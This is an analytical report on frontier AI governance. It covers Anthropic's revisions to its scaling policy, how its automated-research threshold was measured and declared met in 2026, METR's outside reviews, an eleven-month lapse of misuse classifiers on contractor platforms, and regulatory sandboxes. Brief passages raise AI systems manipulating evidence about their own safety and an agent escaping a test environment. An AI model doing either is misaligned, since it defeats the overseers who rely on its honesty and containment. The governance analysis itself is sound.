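| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
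| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic considered likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic adds caveat to AI safety policy in race against rivals* (Purnell) reports that the company would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead. Anthropic can still stop whenever it chooses. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026.

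### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy again in April, May and July 2026. Apart from adjustments to the threshold for automated research, the main changes were:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | States explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
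| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Guarantees the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff, and requires Anthropic to disclose that it has left things out of the public version |

Version 3.2 strengthened the checks on Anthropic's management through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. Version 3.4 narrowed one check and improved another. Anthropic said it narrowed the first because some information in its reports was too sensitive to circulate throughout a growing company.

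The change to the weapons threshold is harder to judge. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a team with expert support make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. The threshold is now easier to cross in one respect, because the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19. It is harder to cross in another, because the model must replace a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have had to recruit. The policy's changelog gives one reason for the change, that the new wording better matches the threat Anthropic has in mind, and cites no test result. The Fish and Wildlife Service showed the effect of its change when it redefined its mallard population. Anthropic could do the same by listing which of its models would cross each version of the threshold.

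### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics accuse Anthropic of abandoning a commitment as soon as keeping it might have become expensive. Many people had understood the pause as binding, and some say they relied on it when deciding where to work. Anthropic had already faced an accusation of backpedalling in the article about Claude Opus 4, nine months before version 3.0. The company replies that it always meant the policy to be a "living document", but a commitment that a company can rewrite at the moment it applies is only a statement of its current intentions. Critics say they expected Anthropic to improve the thresholds and safeguards, but had not expected it to remove the consequence of missing them.

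The escape clause meant that Anthropic's written commitment was always conditional. That weakens the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means the commitment gave the public less assurance than it seemed to. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it.

They were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and they doubt that a Risk Report could have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything like its reports.

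Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they compare the new policy with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came. Relying on the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer Anthropic's decision to admit that it would probably not pause and to publish more about the risks, including those from models it uses only internally.

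They acknowledge that the comparison leaves out some possibilities. Anthropic could have promised a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, the company should be campaigning harder for regulation than it has.

### One company as author, monitor and judge

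Anthropic's own experts draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and whether development should continue. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review, public or private, whenever the Trust asks for one. Otherwise, review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic considers past the research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. In that case, reviewers with no financial interest in the company see the full report and publish their comments. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had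 met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the assessment of whether Anthropic's models might themselves cause harm.

Williams and Freund describe the arrangement as Anthropic "grading its own homework". For example, one goal in the company's Roadmap was to launch ambitious security research projects. Anthropic met it within six weeks by launching the projects, then set more detailed goals for them. A more demanding goal was to develop an internal method of finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards that worked at least as well as its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic built an automated system, compared the results with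 those of bounties it had run from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). This goal did include a benchmark, but Anthropic also wrote the report that used it to judge the result.

Anthropic also revises the policy internally. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. The board approved version 3.0 unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock-market prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

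Institutional capture normally requires a regulator separate from the firms it regulates, but Anthropic is regulating itself. All five working programmes that McCray and colleagues found kept the people who assessed the evidence separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. At Anthropic, both groups report to the same chief executive.

Anthropic has nonetheless kept better records than the staff of the Northwest Forest Plan did. It publishes each version of the policy with a list of changes, and in its review of the first year it even disclosed missing a deadline by three days. Outsiders can see that the rules have changed and argue about why, though they can't stop the changes. In an updated prospectus in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was considering changing the policy again to ensure that humans remain in control of developing frontier models, according to IT之家's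 *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026).

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Each company writes its own and can revise it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow for what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must announce the adjustment publicly. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* warned that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic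 have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

Clauses like these link the companies' policies. If each company may relax its rules when a rival does, one careless release can lead all of them to loosen their rules, even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards can instead strengthen its own, but it applies only when matching them would be little burden.

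Even so, a company could decide on its own to shelve a model just before launch because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A test result would then have changed a decision despite commercial pressure, which is what an if-then commitment is supposed to achieve.

Such a case would only slightly weaken the argument that no company can hold back alone. Shelving one model is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development, since the developer can keep working and release a later model instead. The developer would also have set the standard and run the tests, so the executives who shelved the model could instead have decided that the result was good enough.

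## Anthropic's automated-research threshold: how a trigger was measured and met in 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic singles out this ability because faster AI research could make every other danger in the policy arrive sooner. The company and its outside evaluators had spent nine months arguing about how to tell whether the threshold had been met.

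### Two years' progress in one

Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024 for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. One part covered a model that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the other covered a dramatic acceleration in progress.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) again has a single threshold, which is met if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles. For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and at twice the pace it would otherwise expect. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power,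 explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, and each year's gains multiply those of the year before. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so developers can train models as if they had nine times the computing power. Doubling the pace would make that 81 times. Researchers who work twice as fast won't necessarily double the pace, since they may still have to wait for the same training runs.

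On 8 July Anthropic decided that AI would not meet the threshold if it only offset a slowdown in progress. Suppose that good ideas are getting harder to find and progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI tools restore it. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, yet models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the trend might simply continue instead of accelerating. It wants to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which each model speeds up work on the next, and it concedes that this has been hard to define. The reasoning is sound, but Anthropic ruled out this way of crossing the threshold only a week before 15 July, the date on which its next Risk Report would assess its models.

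### A survey of sixteen employees

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". The company thought Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from being able to fully automate research.

METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models, agreed with the rating but not with the argument for it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that models scored so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer detect improvement, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

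The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, the survey would have recorded that they all thought it unlikely. Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had read only summaries of the conversations.

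METR also found a gap in the argument. If AI ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously before a model could fully replace a researcher. METR accepted the "very low" rating mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that, months after the model's release, there was no credible report of the model automating a field of research.

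METR's review recommended that Anthropic also report leading indicators, such as its spending on research and the efficiency of its algorithms. METR delivered the review on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. Its clearest tests had by then stopped showing gains, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), and Claude was writing a large majority of the code in the company's products. Anthropic said publicly that leading indicators suggested an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

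The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR had access to the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR derived an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures and thought the public version understated it. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

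Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish an estimate of 1.97 from 2. If the estimate's standard error were 0.3, an invented and probably generous figure, there would be about a 46 per cent chance that the true value was above 2. A reader of the public report could easily have assumed that the threshold was further away. Even a figure above 2 would not have shown that the threshold had been met, since the threshold also depends on the cause of the acceleration and whether it is likely to continue.

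METR published a broader study on the same day, based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The published part of the evidence comes from an index that combines the results of many benchmarks:

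| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall range that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic staff had no agreed view. In informal polls, they estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is another reason to be wary of surveys.

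The trend was much harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as showing the old pace with a single jump when Mythos arrived. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, so a regulator who monitored only products on the market could have missed it. After reading the study, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

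### Meeting the threshold on a forecast

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the law required it to describe the risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

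In a document released a day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. These statements are compatible with the filing, because the pace of progress depends on a series of models and Anthropic was counting models it had not yet built.

Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators, which is a good reason to let a forecast set off the trigger. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced it, and the resulting models may be helping with the next round. Nevada's State Engineer made the opposite choice for groundwater, requiring action only when measurements reached a trigger, because the computer models were unreliable. AI forecasts may be no more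 reliable, but waiting for measurements is riskier when progress is accelerating.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic did not allow it to publish them.

### Eleven months without filters

A different failure, which better forecasts would not have revealed, involved the safeguards Anthropic introduced when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025. Until April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with and rate the models to help train them.

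The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. As a result, reviewers had no records of blocked or suspicious requests, although nobody had falsified anything, as happened on the tuna boats.

Anthropic later used another of its models to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people hired to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have caused real harm, but also that it was now more likely to have similar problems it did not know about. Six months after publishing its February estimate of the risk, it raised the estimate from "very low" to "low".

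Part of the action that the ASL-3 trigger required was therefore missing for eleven months, and Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the gap. A regulator would need to check both whether a company has crossed a threshold and whether its promised safeguards are working.

### More access, less to publish

METR depends on Anthropic for access but not for income. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). AI companies do give it free use of their models.

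Its access grew considerably during 2026. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model, plus a questionnaire, an interview and Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. The November study went much further:

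| METR's work | What it could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report | Some unpublished evidence and answers to questions | Could veto or redact the review; did neither |
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | The model, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview | Could review and edit the summary |
| Review of the August report's misalignment section, October | The internal report | Could veto or redact the review; did neither |
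| Study of research acceleration, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For the November study, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, which is better than working under a possible veto. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is serious because publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

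A government inspector with a duty of confidentiality could insist on seeing the evidence without publishing it. Under Anthropic's arrangement, the company could refuse individual requests for data. METR also did not ask to test the unreleased models, so the study rests on Anthropic's records. The policy allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

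### How far ahead the trigger must be

The delays between reports matter more as progress accelerates. If something important had changed at Anthropic just after the February report, the public would have waited more than eight months for an independent view. The next Risk Report came out nearly six months after the February one, and METR published its check of the relevant section twelve weeks later.

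Anthropic's own example makes it possible to work out what eight months is worth. At the old pace, the effective computing power behind its models grows 9 times in a year, and at double the pace it grows 81 times:

| Time that passes | Growth at the old pace | Growth at double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 6 months | 3 times | 9 times |
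| 8 months | 4.3 times | 19 times |

For something that grows exponentially, the latest safe trigger is the harmful level divided by the factor by which it grows during the lead time. With a lead time of eight months, Anthropic would have to act at about a quarter of the harmful level if growth continued at the old pace, but at about a nineteenth if the pace doubled. In that case, a trigger based on the old pace would be more than four times too high.

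These figures are optimistic because they allow no time to build new safeguards after the check, and because they assume the pace stays at double even though the threshold is meant to identify a pace that is still rising. They give only the distance between the trigger and the harmful level, because nobody knows how much effective computing power would be dangerous.

The policy does provide for faster warnings. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a new analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so the deadline does not help if the company is slow to recognize the increased risk.

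### Looking for a better yardstick

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish what share of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The share of research done by AI could give earlier warning than benchmark scores, since it describes the work that leads to the next model. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and check such figures.

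### What crossing the threshold required

For a model or a pace of progress this advanced, Anthropic's policy sets out a plan for the company and more demanding recommendations for the industry. The company plans to carry out ambitious security research and examine its models systematically for dangerous goals. It also plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats from staff and AI systems. Its staff should become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, and an independent reviewer should examine its Risk Reports.

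Anthropic was already working on much of this before November. The plan has no deadline that starts when the company meets the threshold, and it does not require a pause.

The industry recommendations are much stricter. A developer should be able to make a strong case that even a state-backed team or an insider, including the chief executive, could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards on its own.

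The conditional promises to delay and the rule requiring outside review of heavily redacted reports apply to models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. The November filing identified no such model. One of the promises also covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, which Anthropic would find hard to show in a close race.

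Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Like the complete trigger for the perch lake, this one has an indicator, a baseline and a threshold, but it lacks a deadline and requires little new action. That may have made it easier for Anthropic to declare the threshold met, since doing so had much smaller consequences for the company than it would have had under the old policy.

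### The November delay

Twenty days after the filing, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

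The delay does not clearly show that the trigger worked. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he presented the steps as a voluntary start on principles that should become law, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He had already called for a slower pace in September, two months before Anthropic declared the threshold met.

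The six-week delay may not gain much time if smaller experiments and other companies' work continue. In that case, its value depends mostly on how much Anthropic improves its security and alignment in those weeks. The 14-day wait is shorter but acts more directly on what the threshold is meant to detect, because a new model cannot help build a more capable successor during that time.

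## Regulatory sandboxes: supervised trials under relaxed rules

In a regulatory sandbox, a government agency helps set the terms of the trial, whereas METR could study Anthropic's research only on terms the company accepted. A firm tests a new product under the agency's supervision for a limited time, often with some rules relaxed, and officials see how the product works before deciding how to regulate it.

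A regulatory sandbox often lets real customers use the product, unlike a sandbox in computing, which is a closed environment that keeps a program from affecting other systems. The agreement between the firm and the regulator is the customers' main protection, though technical barriers may add to it.

### From application to exit

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox to applicants in 2016. More than 50 countries have since copied it. Under the current procedure, set out in the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a firm applies online and must show that its product is genuinely new, would benefit consumers and needs the FCA's help. Staff take two or three weeks to decide whether the application deserves a full assessment, and a panel of senior officials then takes another 8 to 12 weeks.

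An accepted firm gets a case officer, who helps it plan the test. A firm without a licence applies for a restricted one that covers only the activities in its testing plan. The FCA can also waive a rule, advise on how a rule applies to the product, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action. The test usually lasts about six months. The firm then has three months to submit a final report, and if the test went well it can apply to have the restrictions lifted.

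Every firm needs a plan for ending the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. Other safeguards depend on the product. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes a firm whose software automatically sent customers financial advice. The firm told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that a qualified adviser had checked it. Another firm promised to sell people's homes within 90 days or lend them 95 per cent of the value without interest, so the FCA made it hold enough extra capital to cover its promises.

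In the first two rounds, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 began testing. About a third of the firms that tested in the first round significantly changed their business model before launching more widely. One firm used its exit plan because too few customers wanted the product.

### What the firms gained

The best-known evidence comes from a study written mainly by economists at the Bank for International Settlements. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examined the money raised by British financial technology firms from 2014 to mid-2019, by which time the FCA had admitted 118 firms to its sandbox in five rounds. In the two years after entry, firms raised about 15 per cent more capital than those that entered later, a difference of about $700,000. Their probability of raising any capital increased by 50 per cent.

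The FCA picks the firms it admits, so they might have done better even without the sandbox. Comparing earlier entrants with later ones reduces this problem, because both groups passed the same selection. The researchers also matched sandbox firms with outside firms of similar age, industry and location, and found almost the same effect. The Bank's version of the study, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020, revised 2023), adds that entry made firms more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

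Most of the extra money arrived in the first six months after entry, when few firms could have had final test results to show investors. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that investors treated admission as a sign of quality. They also think the case officers' guidance helped, because firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, are more doubtful about the direct benefit. Firms in the sandbox did better than similar firms outside it, but they did no better after entering than before. This suggests that the FCA attracted or chose stronger firms. But the funding comparison included only 38 sandbox firms, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hellmann and colleagues also found that after one start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in the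 same industry and existing ones raised more money. They interpret this as a benefit to competitors, who can copy arrangements the FCA has accepted.

### What the regulators learned

In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, the law professor Allen (2025) objects to the evidence from the scheme's first decade because a regulator could help every firm in its sandbox raise money and still learn nothing about whether its rules protect the public. Cornelli and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that it was too early to measure the effects on consumers or financial stability.

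The FCA did learn about the market. For example, it saw banks refusing accounts to some sandbox firms in what looked like blanket decisions. It said in 2017 that it would continue to use such insights to make policy, but its report does not name a rule it had changed as a result, which is unsurprising after one year.

Allen also cites Doug Sarro's research on Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. Regulators there kept using the special arrangements long after firms had supposedly left the sandbox. They tended to act on risks that resembled those in traditional finance, or on consumer harm that had already become public, although a sandbox is supposed to reveal unfamiliar risks before they cause harm.

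Regulators may be able to learn what they need with fewer resources than a sandbox takes. A 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre, which Allen quotes, found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live trial. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. Trials across borders were even harder. An international network of financial regulators received 38 applications for joint testing in its first round, and only two firms reached the live stage.

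### The European Union's unfinished network

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or take part in a shared one. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but *Chapter VI* of the amended Act gives states until 2 August 2027. The EU published the amendments on 24 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Many states were not ready, and the trade news site Forkast reports that in June only nine of the 27 had fully designated the authorities that will oversee the Act.

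In August 2025, only Spain had a working sandbox under the Act, and five other states were setting theirs up, according to a count cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. More may have opened by late 2026, but the postponement removed the legal pressure to hurry.

These sandboxes relax the rules less than the FCA's can. The firm and the authority agree on a plan with objectives, methods and a time limit, and the authority advises the firm on how to comply with the Act. A firm that follows the plan and the advice in good faith is protected from fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people.

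At the end of a trial, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The firm can use this report to help show that its product complies, which gives it a reason to cooperate. But the same document then has to record what went wrong and serve as evidence in the firm's favour. The report can become public only if both the firm and the authority agree, and a firm whose product failed has little reason to agree, so outsiders may see mainly the successes. National authorities must also report each year on lessons from their sandboxes and can recommend changes to the Act, which partly makes up for this.

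Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, the EU AI Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. In December the Spanish authority published guidelines on complying with the Act, based on its experience with the sandbox. The main duties for many such systems do not apply until December 2027, so officials and firms could try out the rules before they took effect.

### Utah's learning laboratory

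Utah has tied its sandbox more directly to lawmaking. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which opened in May 2024, supervises trials and recommends changes to state law based on what it learns. Its agreements with companies can reduce fines, give a company time to correct a violation before any penalty, or require it to compensate users. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists agreements with three companies: ElizaChat, whose app schools can offer teenagers for their mental health; Dentacor, which helps diagnose certain dental conditions; and Doctronic, which handles requests to refill prescriptions.

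The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was already drafting legislation by the end of its first year. According to its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024), it had surveyed licensed professionals, toured the state to hear opinions, and set up panels and focus groups. The office had existed for only a few months, so finished trials can hardly have been the main basis for the draft. This supports Allen's argument that regulators can learn about a technology without first relaxing the law.

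In 2026 the Utah Legislature provided for a second kind of agreement. The Better Utah Institute explains that a company and state agencies use it to formally clarify how existing law applies to a product. Some firms may need that certainty more than an exemption.

### Few rules changed by a trial

The published accounts of the British, Spanish and Utah schemes do not identify any rule that officials changed because of a specific trial result. Spain's guidelines come closest, but they explain the law without changing it. The Datasphere Initiative's *How Sandboxes Drive Innovation and Smarter Regulation* describes a health-sector sandbox whose tests led to recommendations for new regulations. In Colombia, a sandbox on privacy and AI contributed to the data-protection authority's first official guidelines on the subject, in 2024. In both cases officials were filling a gap. It is harder to revise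 an existing rule after a trial has shown it to be wrong, as the staff of the Northwest Forest Plan found.

The design of the trials helps explain why this is rare. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox Eligibility Criteria* favour a testing plan with clear objectives and success criteria, which resemble an experiment's predictions. But the trial mostly tests whether the firm's product works and whether people want it, rather than whether the rule works.

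| Part of an adaptive experiment | FCA sandbox | EU AI sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Success criteria, mainly for the product | Objectives agreed in the plan |
| Comparison group | Optional | Not required |
| Published result | Firm reports to the FCA | Exit report, public if both sides agree |
| Duty to act on the result | None to change a rule | None to change a rule |

Sandbox trials can include comparison groups. In one early FCA trial, customers using a savings app saved significantly more than similar customers without it. This showed that the app was useful, but the FCA could not use the result to judge whether any of its rules were too strict or too lax.

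In the trial of automated financial advice, a qualified adviser had to check each recommendation. The FCA could have tested that rule by predicting that the software would make no more mistakes than human advisers, then having advisers check 1,000 recommendations from each without knowing which were which. If it had promised beforehand to publish the error rates, and to drop the extra check if the software did at least as well, the trial would have been a small example of active adaptive management.

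### Selection and close contact

A sandbox also gives regulators a distorted picture of the industry, because firms choose whether to apply. Allen points out that regulators learn nothing from it about firms that designed their products to comply with existing law, or about firms that insist the law does not cover them. The second group may need the most attention. Regulators then narrow the sample further by choosing among the applicants.

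Close contact during the trial can lead to institutional capture. Officials who get most of their information from a firm may come to see the subject as the firm does, especially if they lack the technical knowledge to question it. The agency also has a stake in the firm's success because it selected the firm and helped plan its trial, and Allen worries that the regulator will become a "cheerleader". Such an agency may be reluctant to share bad news with other regulators. Marcelin adds that, in the EU, companies might seek out the country with the least demanding sandbox.

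Defenders can reply that regulators already depend on companies for information about complicated technology, and that a sandbox at least lets regulators ask for it on agreed terms. Good design can also reduce the danger. The FCA publishes its entry criteria, and firms that need a licence must apply separately to its authorisations department, so the case officer does not decide alone. The EU AI Act's *Article 58* calls for common selection criteria across the Union, although as of April 2026 the European Commission had not adopted the detailed rules. Authorities may also involve outsiders, who could include independent researchers and consumer groups.

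None of these measures fully separates the people who help a firm from those who judge what its trial means for the law. An agency could separate them by giving the trial data to a team that had no part in selecting or advising the firm. The working programmes of planned adaptation likewise separated assessors from decision-makers.

### Frontier developers and risks that spread

The three companies in Utah apply AI to health care, and none of them develops frontier models. Frontier developers have less reason to join a sandbox, since participation is voluntary and a company that can already release its model to the public gains little from permission to test it on a few hundred people. Frontier developers also do not need help attracting investors.

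The amended AI Act creates a possible route for them. It allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to run a sandbox for the systems it supervises directly, including products a company builds on its own general-purpose model. But smaller companies must get priority. The Commission's draft rules would also let authorities charge larger companies to take part in sandboxes, while access would be free for smaller ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

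Even if a frontier developer joined, a small trial would reveal little about rare harms. If none of *n* customers comes to harm, and each faces the same independent risk, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as:

upper limit of the harm rate ≈ 3 ÷ n (with 95 per cent confidence)

After a trial with 500 customers and no harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 people in every million. A regulator might accept that for an app that sometimes gives poor savings advice. But suppose one user in a million wants help making a biological weapon. A random group of 500 users would have only a 0.05 per cent chance of including such a person, and the chance would be even lower if the developer chose the testers. Experts who try to misuse the model would reveal far more, and they can do so without any customers.

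Sandbox safeguards also work only if the regulator can contain and repair the damage. When firms tested money transfers using digital currencies, the FCA often made them guarantee full refunds for lost funds. A frontier AI trial could cause harm that cannot be reversed, such as an epidemic or the theft of a model, even if the number of customers is limited. An AI agent that escapes its test environment can also harm people who never agreed to take part.

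Speed is also a problem, as it was for the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported. An FCA trial takes more than a year if it uses all the time normally allowed for assessment, preparation, testing and reporting, so the final report could describe a model that the company no longer sells.

A sandbox could be more useful for frontier AI if officials used it to test their own supervision while every safeguard stayed on in deployed models. For example, a developer could secretly switch off a filter on an isolated copy of its model, and inspectors could see how long they took to notice. Anthropic's filters were missing from its contractor platforms for eleven months before anyone noticed.

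## The EU AI Act and California's SB 53: laws that provide for their own revision

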